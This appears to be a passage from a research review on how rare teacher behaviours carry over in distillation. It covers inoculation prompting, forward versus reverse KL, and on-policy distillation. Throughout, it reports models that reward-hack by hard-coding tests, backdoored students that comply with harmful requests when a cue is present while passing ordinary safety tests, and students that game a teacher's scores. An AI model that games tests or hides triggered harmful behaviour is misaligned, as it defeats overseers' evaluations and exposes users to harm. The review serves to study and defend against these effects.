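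Riché and Warncke argue in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (2026) that what a model learns can become tied to any fixed text in its training prompts. In one of their seven set-ups, they trained a model on playful French answers, with an instruction that asked for playfulness. They wanted to suppress only the playfulness, but the model showed less of both traits on other prompts. When they replaced the fixed instruction with thousands of rephrasings, most of the French came back and playfulness increased only slightly. In most other set-ups, rephrasing brought back the unwanted trait as well.

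Riché and Warncke also raise an objection to the coding experiments. If an instruction describes everything that the training solutions do, the model can already produce them and may learn nothing, good or bad. A test that measured only hacking would count this as successful inoculation. The objection can't explain why some models in the original experiment wrote more correct code than before, but Riché and Warncke had trouble reproducing that experiment. Most of their own results rest on a single training run per condition.

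Both effects therefore seem to occur, in proportions that vary by case. Tan and colleagues give a clear example of selective learning in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They trained a model on answers always written in Spanish and in capital letters, under the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." On other prompts, the model wrote in English but still in capitals. If the instruction had worked only as a cue, both habits should have disappeared.

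### When the instruction comes back

If the behaviour is tied to an instruction, anyone who gives the instruction can bring it back. Africa and Holmes tested this with the original wording, two paraphrases and two versions with one word changed. The table gives the percentage of new problems on which Qwen3.6-27B hard-coded its answer.

| Training | Without the instruction | With the instruction or a variant |
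|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 31.5% |
| Ordinary SFT on hacks | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| Inoculation with added clean examples | 4.9% | 75.6% |
| Inoculation with an untypeable token | 4.4% | 29.7% |

The inoculated model hacks far more often on request than the untrained one, so it did learn to hack, but only conditionally. Africa and Holmes's own method, in the last row, replaces the English instruction with a new token that users can't type, and removes that token before deployment. Typing the English instruction then has about the same effect as it does on the untrained model. They conclude from several tests that the method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. The method also failed to prevent harassment and agreement with wrong answers.

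A request to hack is easy to notice, but unrelated and even opposite instructions can also bring a behaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* reports an experiment in which GPT-4.1 was trained on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 examples in a distinctive format whose answers matched Hitler's biography. When asked its name in that format, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most runs when the model was tested without it. When the researchers restored the instruction, the rate rose to almost 100%. The rate was also substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although it varied widely between training runs.

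Tan and colleagues had already noticed something similar with insecure code. The prompt "You write insecure code" still made inoculated models broadly misaligned, although it had not appeared in training. This may be because the student doesn't learn the exact condition its developer intended. Every training prompt contained the whole instruction, so the data didn't show which words mattered or that "never" should reverse the instruction.

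The student's misalignment also depends on which model wrote the training answers. *Conditional misalignment* also trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to give such answers. When the instruction was present again, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Distillation always uses another model's answers, the case that produced more misalignment here. Including the teacher's reasoning may help, since it often explains why the odd answer is appropriate. DeepSeek-V3.1, trained on another model's answers, was misaligned 3.1% of the time with the reasoning included and 6.3% with it removed.

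*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tries to repair a model after inoculation by training it to give the same answers when the instruction is present as it gives to ordinary prompts. In effect, this sets the same target rate for both contexts.

### Hacks that nobody has found

Inoculation requires an instruction that names the behaviour, but the developer in the running example doesn't know that the 100 hacks exist. A vague instruction may not be enough. Prasanna and colleagues tried six training prompts in their experiment on a teacher's preference for an animal. The prompts ranged from a standard assistant prompt and the words "Lorem ipsum" to statements that the student loved animals in general or loved the particular animal. The student's gains in mathematics were about the same with all six, but its preference for the animal fell as the prompt described that preference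 more precisely, and the vaguer prompts failed to suppress it. A developer who suspects only that something is wrong with the teacher can't write a prompt that precise.

The problem is less serious if the developer knows the behaviour but not which trajectories it affects, because they could put the instruction in front of all 10,000. The evidence on such mixtures conflicts, as two groups of researchers found when they compared results under *Inoculation prompting*, the forum post that announced their papers. Wichers and colleagues got good results with one instruction for a mixture of half hacks and half correct solutions. Tan and colleagues used data in which half of the examples contained a trigger phrase and insecure code. Telling the model that it had a malicious behaviour helped much less than telling it that the behaviour occurred only when the prompt contained an unusual token, presumably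 because only the second statement was true of all the examples.

No result from either group covers a mixture with 1% hacks. If the untrained model hacks 80% of the time when asked and only 1% of the training examples comply, the formula from Wichers and colleagues predicts that training would reduce hacking under the instruction. With k equal to 1 on the log-odds scale, the rate without the instruction would also fall, from 1% to about one in 40,000. This extrapolates a long way from the toy data. It also has a drawback, because 99% of the examples would teach the student to ignore the instruction. When Wichers and colleagues inoculated entirely clean data, task performance didn't drop significantly, but the Reddit model became worse at following instructions in general.

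The developer could instead add the instruction only to trajectories that a detector flags. If the detector finds 80 of the 100 hacks, the other 20 remain among the 9,920 trajectories without the instruction, so the target rate for ordinary prompts is about 0.2%. Deleting the 80 flagged trajectories would give the same target without teaching the student to hack on request. Inoculation is therefore more useful when the flagged trajectories also contain something worth learning, or when they make up too much of the data to discard.

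## Would reverse KL make the student drop the rare behaviour?

A developer who doesn't know about the 100 hacks can't write an instruction that names them, but can choose a different loss. Reverse KL is often described as mode-seeking, which suggests that a student trained with it would keep the teacher's common behaviours and lose one that occurs once in a hundred attempts.

Gu, Dong and colleagues introduced reverse KL to language-model distillation in *MiniLLM* (2023) for much the same reason. They argue that a large teacher can continue an open-ended prompt in many more ways than a small student can represent. Under forward KL, the student has to cover all of these, so it also gives probability to text that the teacher would almost never write. Under reverse KL, the student can concentrate on the teacher's main modes and skip what they call "long-tail variants".

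Gu and colleagues trained students with between 120 million and 7 billion parameters, using teachers with up to 13 billion. After training on about 12,500 instructions, the students consistently scored higher than students distilled in the standard way, and the researchers describe the loss of diversity as negligible. They measured word overlap with reference answers, ratings by GPT-4 and human preferences, none of which would show what happened to a behaviour with a probability of 1%.

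### The cost of leaving the hack out

Reverse KL splits into hacks and honest work in the same way as forward KL, but the weights are now the student's rates instead of the teacher's:

KL(Q || P) = kl(q || p) + q × KL(within hacks) + (1 − q) × KL(within honest work)

kl(q || p) = q ln (q/p) + (1 − q) ln [(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

For a student that never hacks, the reverse KL, kl(q || p), is −ln(1 − p), where p is the teacher's probability of hacking. With p = 0.01, this is about 0.010 nats, whereas the forward KL is infinite.

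*TMPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for diffusion models, gives the textbook version of this argument. It says that under reverse KL a model can collapse to a single mode "without penalty", because an output with zero probability adds nothing to the sum. But the probability that the student takes away from hacks has to go to other outputs, which then become more probable than they are under the teacher. This excess produces the 0.010 nats of reverse KL. The divergence rises with the missing behaviour's share of the teacher's outputs, to 0.69 nats at 50% and 4.6 nats at 99%.

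If the student can change its log-odds of hacking and nothing else, the slope of the loss is

slope = q(1 − q) × [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))]

The term in square brackets is the gap between the student's and the teacher's log-odds. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, derive the same expression for the probability of a single token. The table compares this expression with the forward-KL slope, q − p, for p = 0.01.

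| Student's rate q | Extra loss under reverse KL (nats) | Slope under reverse KL | Slope under forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | +1.15 | +0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.041 | +0.078 | +0.040 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.0067 | −0.0023 | −0.009 |
| 0.000001 | 0.010 | −0.000009 | −0.010 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0 (limit) | −0.010 (limit) |

The factor q(1 − q) makes the slope under reverse KL almost vanish when the student hardly ever hacks. When the student hacks one time in a million, the slope under forward KL is about 1,100 times as large. In plain gradient descent on the log-odds alone, reverse KL raises the rate from 1 in a million to only about 1.01 in a million in the time forward KL takes to raise it to 0.5%. Reverse KL would take about 135 times as long to reach 0.5%, and most developers would stop training well before then.

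This protection depends heavily on the student's initial hacking rate. If the student starts at 0.1%, reverse KL takes only a little over twice as long as forward KL to reach 0.5%. Reverse KL therefore helps a student that practically never hacked before distillation, but not one that already hacked occasionally.

### The same minimum

Like forward KL, reverse KL is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are equal. A student that can represent the teacher therefore reaches the minimum of either loss at q = p.

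Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, show this from the slopes. If the student gives token j the probability Q(j) and the teacher gives it P(j), the slopes of the two losses in the student's logit for that token are:

forward KL: Q(j) − P(j)

reverse KL: Q(j) × [ln(Q(j)/P(j)) − KL(Q || P)]

The reverse-KL slope is zero for every token only if ln(Q(j)/P(j)) is the same for all tokens. The student's probabilities are then the teacher's multiplied by a constant, and because both sets sum to 1, the constant is 1. So if the student can adjust each logit separately, training can settle only where the two distributions match.

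In toy experiments by Wu and colleagues, students trained with either forward or reverse KL matched teacher distributions of several shapes after 200 epochs. They conclude that reverse KL isn't really mode-seeking in language-model distillation. When they distilled actual models for 10 or 20 epochs, the two losses also gave similar scores for word overlap with reference answers. Reverse KL scored higher in five of six comparisons, by at most 1.7 points, and forward KL scored 0.8 points higher in the other.

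Zucchet and Linderman add that the two losses have nearly the same slope near the minimum. For example, if the student hacks 1.1% of the time and the teacher 1%, the slope is 0.00100 under forward KL and 0.00105 under reverse KL. The choice of loss therefore matters only while the student's rate is some distance from the teacher's.

Reverse KL lowers the rate of a student that hacks too often, but only to the teacher's rate. If the teacher hacks 1% of the time and the student 5%, reverse KL pushes the student's rate down about twice as strongly as forward KL does, and the push stops when the student reaches 1%. So after the same training on the same teacher, a student that started at 5% may hack about 1% of the time, while one that started at one in a million still almost never hacks.

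Earlier training stages matter for the same reason. If a developer first runs SFT on the teacher's trajectories to give the student a reasonable start, the student may already hack about 1% of the time when training with reverse KL begins. In that case the slope of the reverse KL is zero, so training on it doesn't change the rate. Gu and colleagues also began with fine-tuning, but on answers written by people.

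### Bad habits that the teacher doesn't share

Reverse KL is much better at removing behaviours that the student has and the teacher lacks. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated model that differs slightly from a reference distribution. Adding a mode that made up 5% of the model's outputs and was very improbable under the reference raised forward KL by about 0.05 nats and reverse KL by about 0.70. The increase in forward KL is close to −ln 0.95, and reverse KL rises by a similarly small amount when a student drops a behaviour that makes up 5% of the teacher's outputs.

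Suppose the student hacks 1% of the time before distillation and the teacher only once in a million attempts. The slope that lowers the student's rate is 0.091 under reverse KL and 0.010 under forward KL. Reverse KL is therefore the better choice for a developer with an honest teacher and a student that sometimes hacks.

This also explains why, early in Wu and colleagues' toy runs, reverse KL fitted the tail of the teacher's distribution better, while forward KL fitted the most probable tokens better. That result seems to contradict the idea that reverse KL ignores rare behaviours. Wu and colleagues point out that the ratio Q/P, and with it the loss, can become very large where the teacher's probability is small. But this happens only when the student gives an unlikely token too much probability. If it gives the token too little, the factor Q(j) keeps the slope small. Reverse KL therefore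 removes excess probability from the tail faster than it adds missing probability.

### Why one Gaussian is a poor model of a student

Gu and colleagues illustrate mode-seeking in the usual way, by fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture of several. Under reverse KL, the Gaussian settles on one peak. If two equally common peaks are far apart, matching one of them exactly still leaves a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The Gaussian can't reduce this loss further because it has only a mean and a width. Small shifts towards the other peak make the fit worse, so the Gaussian usually stays at whichever peak it reached first.

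A softmax student doesn't get stuck in the same way, because if it gives nearly all its probability to one of two equally common tokens, it can immediately lower the loss by raising the other token's logit. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) compares the two cases. A Gaussian showed the textbook behaviour under each loss, but a model with a separate logit for every outcome came close to the whole target under both.

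A language model can always represent a second peak, so the reason a single Gaussian loses a rare behaviour doesn't apply to it. If the model doesn't learn the hack under reverse KL, either the gradient was too small for the available training time or the weights that control this choice also control other predictions.

Researchers also disagree about whether reverse KL explains the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning, where developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the common form of this training amounts to minimising reverse KL towards a target distribution:

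target probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.001, a common setting, a reward advantage of just 0.1 makes one of two outputs that are equally likely under the reference more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. The target then has a single peak, so even a model that matches it perfectly has little diversity. By contrast, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward for which the target is a mixture of two Gaussians, and the best solution under reverse KL reproduces both.

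In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute mode collapse to reverse KL itself, which they find reinforces the first successful solution instead of keeping several. The two explanations may be compatible, since GX-Chen and colleagues describe where training would end and Li and colleagues describe how it proceeds. Plain distillation has no reward. Its target is the teacher's own distribution, which includes the hack at 1%, so if the student loses the hack, the target can't be the reason.

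### Students that can't match the teacher

Zucchet and Linderman also trained their toy student with reverse KL. When there were more contexts than the student could fit, its entropy was lower than the teacher's, whereas under forward KL it was higher. But when the number of contexts became very large, or the teacher spread its probability over many tokens, the student's entropy was higher than the teacher's under reverse KL as well.

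This reversal follows from another way of writing the loss:

KL(Q || P) = −Σ Q(y) ln P(y) − (student's entropy)

The sum is smallest when the student concentrates on the teacher's most probable tokens, while the entropy term favours spreading out. If the teacher gives many tokens similar probabilities, the sum barely depends on which of them the student favours, and the entropy term dominates. So even a student that is too small for its teacher doesn't always become narrower under reverse KL. Zucchet and Linderman didn't see average entropy rise when they distilled real language models, though they expect it to in some contexts.

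Luong and colleagues accept that the two losses have the same minimum but argue that real students are too small to reach it. They also argue that vocabulary size matters. In their toy experiment with 1,000 possible tokens, both losses had reached similar solutions by epoch 300. With 50,000, reverse KL was far ahead by then, because it quickly moved probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones.

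Their distilled language models were also overconfident under reverse KL. The models' average confidence was 0.91, compared with 0.75 under forward KL, and was higher than the teacher's. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.600 under reverse KL and 0.755 under forward KL. Another measure of diversity, based on the overlap between different answers, was almost the same for both. The choice of measure may therefore partly determine whether reverse KL appears to reduce diversity a lot, as these results suggest, or very little, as Gu and colleagues report.

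Luong and colleagues trace the overconfidence to the weights in the loss. They single out one target token, for which the student has probability q and the teacher p, and split reverse KL into two terms:

KL(Q || P) = kl(q || p) + (1 − q) × KL(among the other tokens)

The student can reduce the last term by matching the other tokens better, but also simply by raising q. For a fixed mismatch among the other tokens, the loss is lowest when

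ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + KL(among the other tokens)

Suppose the teacher gives the solution file a probability of 99% and the student's mismatch among the remaining tokens is 1 nat. The student then gives the solution file about 99.6%, and the total probability of all other tokens falls from 1% to 0.37%. The test file is one of these tokens, so its probability will usually fall too.

To prevent this, Luong and colleagues replace the weight 1 − q with a constant, so that raising q no longer reduces the last term. Their version gave better answers and more diversity, but it wouldn't necessarily bring back a missing hack. If the only two choices are the solution file and the test file, there is only one other token, so there can be no mismatch among the other tokens and the loss is the same as ordinary reverse KL.

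### When the hack is easier to imitate

The same balance applies to whole trajectories. If the student's mismatches within hacks and within honest work stay fixed, reverse KL is lowest when

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + KL(within honest work) − KL(within hacks)

A student that imitates hacks worse than honest work should therefore hack less often than its teacher. If the teacher hacks 1% of the time, and the student's hacks are 1 nat further from the teacher's than its honest work is, the hacking rate that minimises reverse KL is 0.37%. But a small student may find hacks easier to imitate, because test edits are short and similar while honest solutions are long and varied. It should then hack more often than its teacher. If the mismatch is 3 nats larger for honest work, which is only 0.003 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, the rate that minimises reverse KL is about 17%.

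Forward KL doesn't have this problem, because it weights the two mismatches by the teacher's rates, which the student can't change.

The calculation applies only if training accounts for how an early choice affects the mismatch later in the trajectory. Gu and colleagues' method partly does this, since it scores each token by the teacher's and student's probabilities for the tokens that follow. They saw students, especially small ones, get high scores from the teacher by producing degenerate text such as repeated phrases. To counter this, they drew each training token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student probabilities.

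Zucchet and Linderman say that most distillation methods compare the two models one token at a time and ignore how a token affects later contexts. The choice between the solution file and the test file then depends on the probabilities at that point, not on how well the student can complete either kind of trajectory. The student therefore has no incentive to choose whatever is easiest to imitate, but honest work also loses most of the advantage it would have if the student were bad at hacking.

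### When hacking is the teacher's main mode

Reverse KL favours whatever the teacher does most often on a given task, whether or not it is good. Suppose that 1% of tasks have a test that no honest solution can pass, and that the teacher hacks on 80% of those tasks and on no others. The behaviour looks rare because its overall rate is only 0.8%. But on those tasks, a student that never hacked would have an extra loss of −ln 0.2, or 1.6 nats, while one that always hacked would have an extra loss of only −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats.

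If the student recognises these tasks and concentrates on the teacher's main mode, it hacks on all of them, and its overall rate rises to 1%. Gu and colleagues expect focusing on the main modes to make answers more correct. That is reasonable where the teacher is usually right, but the same focus makes the student hack more on tasks where the teacher usually hacks.

### Intermediate losses and higher temperatures

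Developers can also choose a loss between forward and reverse KL. *Explain in Your Own Words* (Kim and Baek, 2026) uses the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the teacher and the student with a mixture of both. A weight β between 0 and 1 sets the teacher's share of the mixture. The slope of this loss approaches that of forward KL as β goes to 0 and that of reverse KL as β goes to 1. For any β in between, dropping the hack raises the loss by a finite amount, because the mixture still contains some of the teacher's hacks.

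The effect of a loss between forward and reverse KL is hard to predict from the two extremes. In Zucchet and Linderman's toy model, students trained with losses closer to reverse KL had smoothly decreasing entropy early in training, but at convergence the entropy dropped abruptly at a certain setting of the loss.

Whether forward or reverse KL works better also depends on the temperature. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, report that reverse KL gave better results at a temperature of 1, but forward KL was consistently better at higher temperatures. They attribute this to the less probable tokens, which gain much more influence on forward KL than on reverse KL when a higher temperature flattens the distributions.

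A high temperature can make reverse KL less effective at keeping a clean student from learning the hack. In the earlier choice between two files, the student's probability for the test file is one in a million and the teacher's is 1%. A temperature of 4 flattens these to about 3% and 24%. The slope under forward KL is then only about three times as large as under reverse KL, compared with 1,100 times at a temperature of 1. The numbers would differ with many other tokens in the vocabulary, but a student trained with reverse KL at a high temperature could pick up the hack much faster than at a temperature of 1.

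### Access to the teacher's probabilities

Developers can use reverse KL only if they can read the teacher's probabilities, and it trains the student to match the teacher's own behaviour rather than the contents of a filtered dataset. Suppose they find and delete all 100 hacks. In the 9,900 honest trajectories that remain, the teacher still gives the test file a probability of 0.01 when it chooses which file to open. SFT on the remaining text pushes the student's hack rate towards zero, but training on the teacher's full probabilities, with either forward or reverse KL, pushes it towards 1%.

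## Does on-policy distillation pass rare behaviours on?

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the trajectories and the teacher only scores their tokens. The training data therefore contains no teacher-written hacks that a filter could miss, and no hacks at all if the student never hacks. But the teacher's probabilities still reflect its own rare behaviours, and the student may learn those behaviours from the probabilities.

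### How the training loop works

Agarwal and colleagues introduced on-policy distillation for language models in 2023. In SFT, the student trains on text written by the teacher, which differs from the text the student writes itself. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch. Developers of recent models, including Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, have used it (Gan, Li and colleagues, *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, 2026). Jin and colleagues cite earlier work in which it matched reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks with a tenth of the computation.

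In its common form, the training repeats four steps:

1. The student writes a trajectory for each prompt in a batch.
2. The teacher reads these trajectories and computes its own probability for each token, given everything before it.
3. Each token gets a score, ln P(token | context) − ln Q(token | context), where P is the teacher's probability and Q the student's.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers that of tokens with negative scores, more strongly for larger scores. The updated student then writes the next batch.

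Averaged over the tokens the student might write in a given context, the score equals minus the reverse KL. The loop therefore minimises reverse KL one token at a time, in contexts the student produces. The table shows the scores at the point where the model opens either the test file or the solution file, for a teacher that hacks 1% of the time.

| Student's rate | Expected hacks in 10,000 trajectories | Score for the test file | Score for the solution file |
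|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | −1.6 | +0.04 |
| 1% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 10 | +2.3 | −0.009 |
| One in a million | 0.01 | +9.2 | −0.010 |

A student that hacks too often gets a negative score each time it opens the test file, so it hacks less often. If it hacks too rarely, it gets a positive score when it opens the file, but it may never open it.

In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026), Luo, Qi and colleagues derive the exact gradient of reverse KL between whole trajectories, which weights each token by its own score plus the scores of all later tokens. This loop, like other common implementations, keeps only the token's own score, which makes the updates less noisy but biased. The push for or against opening the test file then depends only on how often the two models open it at that point.

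### One token, sixteen tokens or the whole vocabulary

The loop above scores only the token that the student wrote. Developers can also compare the two models' probabilities for a short list of k tokens, or for every token in the vocabulary, which takes much more memory and computation. Luo and colleagues call these three versions sampled-token, top-k and full-vocabulary.

The sampled-token version has the same average gradient as the full-vocabulary version, but the average can be misleading for a rare behaviour. For the student in the last row of the table, the full-vocabulary version raises the log-odds of hacking by the same tiny amount on every visit to this point. With sampled tokens, almost all of the increase comes from the one visit in a million on which the student opens the test file. Every other visit contributes about a thousandth of the full-vocabulary amount.

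With a top-k list, it matters whether the list comes from the teacher or the student. The test file is the teacher's second most probable option, so it is among the teacher's 16 most probable tokens but may not be among the student's.

Zucchet and Linderman compare two common ways to treat the remaining tokens. The first rescales both models' probabilities to sum to 1 over the listed tokens, so a test file outside the list has no effect. The second groups all unlisted tokens into one extra category. The teacher's 1% then pushes the student towards unlikely tokens in general, without favouring the test file over the others. In their toy model, both the source of the list and the treatment of the remaining tokens changed the student's entropy considerably.

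### Learning a hack without attempting it

A student that hacks once in a million attempts has about a 1% chance of producing a hack in 10,000 trajectories. On-policy distillation therefore gives it almost no training on the steps that follow opening the test file, whereas SFT on the running example's data would train it on 100 complete hacks.

It does reach the branching token in every trajectory, though. If the teacher gives the solution file a lower probability than the student does, the solution file gets a negative score and training lowers its probability. The softmax redistributes the lost probability among the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the test file gains a little even though the student didn't choose it.

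The size of this effect depends on how often the teacher hacks in that context. If it hacks 1% of the time, the score for the solution file is −0.01. If it hacks 90% of the time, because the context contains some cue for hacking, the score is −2.3, about 230 times as large. Honest trajectories therefore carry much more information about a hack the teacher usually uses in a narrow context than about one that is rare everywhere.

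A student that can already edit files may not need much practice with the rest of the hack. In that case, it mainly has to learn the choice at the branching token.

### Separating the loss from the source of the data

On-policy distillation differs from SFT in its loss and in which model generates the trajectories. Either difference could change how much of the teacher's range the student keeps. Zucchet and Linderman tested the two differences separately by training Qwen3-0.6B-Base on mathematics problems with three larger Qwen3 models as teachers. For each teacher, they combined forward and reverse KL with teacher-generated and student-generated trajectories.

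Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both sources of data. Student-written trajectories gave slightly higher entropy than teacher-written ones, but this effect was a half to a third as large as the effect of the KL direction. The loss of entropy in on-policy distillation therefore comes mainly from reverse KL, and the student's own trajectories slightly counteract it. Each curve comes from a single training run.

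But average entropy says little about any one behaviour, and experiments that count a specific behaviour give a rather different picture.

### Behaviours tied to a cue

In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used teachers trained to behave normally on most prompts but comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a certain cue. The teachers complied on at least 85% of prompts with the cue and at most 10% of prompts without it. The students started without this training, and 2% of their prompts contained the cue.

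The table compares four ways of training the same student on 9,600 prompts, about 190 of them with the cue. The teacher and student were both versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and each training run made one pass through the prompts.

| Training | Trajectories written by | Harmful compliance with the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation (reverse KL) | Student | 89.2% | 15.8% |
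| SFT on the teacher's outputs | Teacher | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Forward KL on full probabilities | Teacher | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Offline reverse KL | Teacher | 53.3% | 16.7% |

By the earlier argument about conditional rates, all four students should approach the teacher's rate on prompts with the cue. The three that trained on teacher-written text are well below it, probably because one pass over fewer than 200 of these prompts wasn't enough. The comparison therefore mainly shows that on-policy distillation transfers the behaviour faster, not that it would end at a higher rate.

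The choice of loss made little difference on teacher-written text. The three rates are within nine points of each other, and Fu and colleagues give each a margin of 3 to 10 points. Switching from teacher-written to student-written trajectories under reverse KL added 36 points. Zucchet and Linderman found the opposite pattern, with the loss mattering more than the source of the data. The results are compatible because Zucchet and Linderman average uncertainty over every token, while Fu and colleagues count a single behaviour. Fu and colleagues' comparison doesn't include forward KL on student-written trajectories, so we can't tell from it whether those trajectories help in general or only in combination with reverse KL.

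The faster transfer may happen because the student's own refusals contain many points at which the teacher would still switch to complying. At each of these points, continuing the refusal can receive a negative score. When the teacher writes the trajectory, it complies from the start, so the student gets this correction at only a few early tokens. Fu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

They did test whether the student has to produce the harmful text itself. In a separate series of runs, they removed every harmful student trajectory before the teacher scored it. Compliance with the cue still rose with the share of cue prompts, much as before, so the teacher's probabilities on harmless trajectories were enough to teach the behaviour. These runs used the teacher's probabilities over the full vocabulary, which also gave the student information about tokens it hadn't written. Training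 only on sampled tokens might give a weaker result.

Two further experiments confirm that the teacher's probabilities transmit the behaviour. In the first, Fu and colleagues averaged the teacher's predictions for the same prompt with and without the cue, and used the average in both cases. Compliance fell substantially, and almost no difference in compliance remained between prompts with and without the cue. In the second, they swapped the two predictions for half of the prompt pairs, which also weakened the link between the cue and the behaviour and sometimes reversed it.

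When the cue appeared in 0.5% of prompts rather than 2%, compliance still reached 32% to 72% across four teacher-student pairs. Students also picked up harmless behaviours, such as an unusual writing style, which they used on 69% to 77% of the prompts containing its cue.

### Ten prompts and sixteen passes

Luo and colleagues studied the same kind of behaviour with smaller datasets and more passes. They trained each student on 1,000 ordinary prompts plus 10 to 100 prompts with a cue, using lists of the student's 16 most probable tokens. The table gives the rate of harmful answers to prompts with the cue when teacher and student were both based on Qwen2.5-3B. The percentages in the headings are the number of prompts with a cue divided by the 1,000 ordinary prompts.

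| Passes through the data | 10 cue prompts (1%) | 30 cue prompts (3%) | 50 cue prompts (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 16.0% |
| 8 | 2.4% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| 12 | 44.7% | 73.2% | 67.0% |

With only ten cue prompts, the rate was near zero after eight passes but about 67% after sixteen. A developer who stopped after eight passes would have found almost nothing, even with the right cue.

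The number of times the student sees the cue doesn't fully explain these results. Ten prompts over twelve passes give a rate of 44.7%, while thirty prompts over four passes give 2.2%, although both produce 120 trajectories with the cue. The number of successive updates may matter too, as in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments.

Before distillation, the 3B student gave harmful answers to about a third of these requests, with or without the cue. After eight passes with ten cue prompts, both rates were slightly above 2%. The student first learned to refuse in general, and only later learned to make an exception for the cue. Its rate without the cue stayed below 5% in all these runs, so an ordinary safety test would have shown a clear improvement.

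Transfer was weaker when the teacher was larger than the student. With a 3B teacher and a 1.5B student, the rate after eight passes was close to zero with 10 or 30 cue prompts, about 20% with 50, and about 40% with 70. With 10 cue prompts, the rate stayed near zero through all sixteen passes.

But students sometimes picked up the behaviour even when they differed in size from their teacher. With 100 cue prompts, the 1.5B student gave harmful answers 98% of the time, compared with 88% for its 3B teacher. Luo and colleagues used greedy decoding, which may explain part of the difference.

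The speed of transfer also depended on the version of the loss. In the 3B pair with ten cue prompts, the rate after twelve passes was 1.9% with sampled-token training and 44.7% with top-k training. Luo and colleagues slowed transfer further by capping the scores, which limited the effect of any single token. For the 1.5B student with 50 cue prompts, the rates after sixteen passes were 96% with top-k, 80% with sampled tokens and 20% with capped scores. But in the 3B pair, the benefit of capping had almost disappeared after twelve passes.

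### Why the behaviour appears late

The late, steep rise resembles what reverse KL should produce when the student rarely shows the behaviour at first, because the gradient is almost zero at low rates. The table shows how strong the push towards the behaviour is in a context where the teacher shows it 90% of the time.

| Student's rate | Push under reverse KL | Push under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
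| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Under reverse KL, the push to raise the student's rate of a behaviour grows as that rate rises, until the rate is fairly high. In plain gradient descent on the log-odds alone, going from 0.1% to 1% takes more than five times as long as going from 1% to 50%. Under forward KL, the second increase takes longer than the first.

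Luo and colleagues give a closely related explanation. A token that isn't on the student's list gets no score, so its probability changes only through the softmax, in proportion to its current value. They also measured how often the student's most probable token matched the teacher's in the teacher's responses to cue prompts. With ten cue prompts, this agreement rose slowly over the first eight passes while the rate of harmful answers hardly changed, and then both rose faster.

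The claim that the vanishing gradient causes the delay is still an inference. Training on the ordinary prompts may also contribute, because it first teaches the student to refuse, which moves it into the range where the reverse-KL gradient is weakest. Part of the delay may also come from the evaluation, because the measured compliance rate for a prompt stays at zero until compliance is the student's most probable answer.

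Fu and colleagues' results don't clearly support the gradient explanation either. If the vanishing gradient had a large effect in their experiment, offline reverse KL should have been far behind forward KL, but the rates were 53% and 62%, with overlapping margins of error. A better test would be to train on student-written trajectories with forward KL and measure the behaviour by repeated sampling.

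Top-k training may be faster partly because of an error in its gradient. In the form that Luo and colleagues describe, the loss omits every token outside the list. The student can then lower the loss by moving probability to omitted tokens, regardless of how probable the teacher considers them. In the example of a student that hacks once in a million attempts, their formula produces a gradient towards the test file about 100 times as large as on an ordinary visit with sampled tokens. Once the test file enters the list, the loss trains the student directly towards the teacher's probability for it. Some implementations of top-k avoid this error.

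### When the teacher scores faults highly

On-policy distillation can also amplify a behaviour that the teacher hardly ever shows. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) found this in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* when they used Qwen3-4B to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on reasoning problems, limiting each answer to about 8,000 tokens. The table shows how the models answered competition mathematics problems.

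| Model | Answers cut off at the limit | Answers with severe repetition | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2.1% | 0% | 19.6% |
| Student before training | 4.1% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Student after training | 99.4% | 38.0% | 5.4% |

Cui and colleagues treat the teacher as an implicit reward model, because it scores the student's answers rather than supplying its own. Before training, they ranked the student's answers by their average score from the teacher. Overlong, repetitive answers were rare overall but more common among those with the highest scores, and training then made them common. Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the student's answers score higher with the teacher while getting worse.

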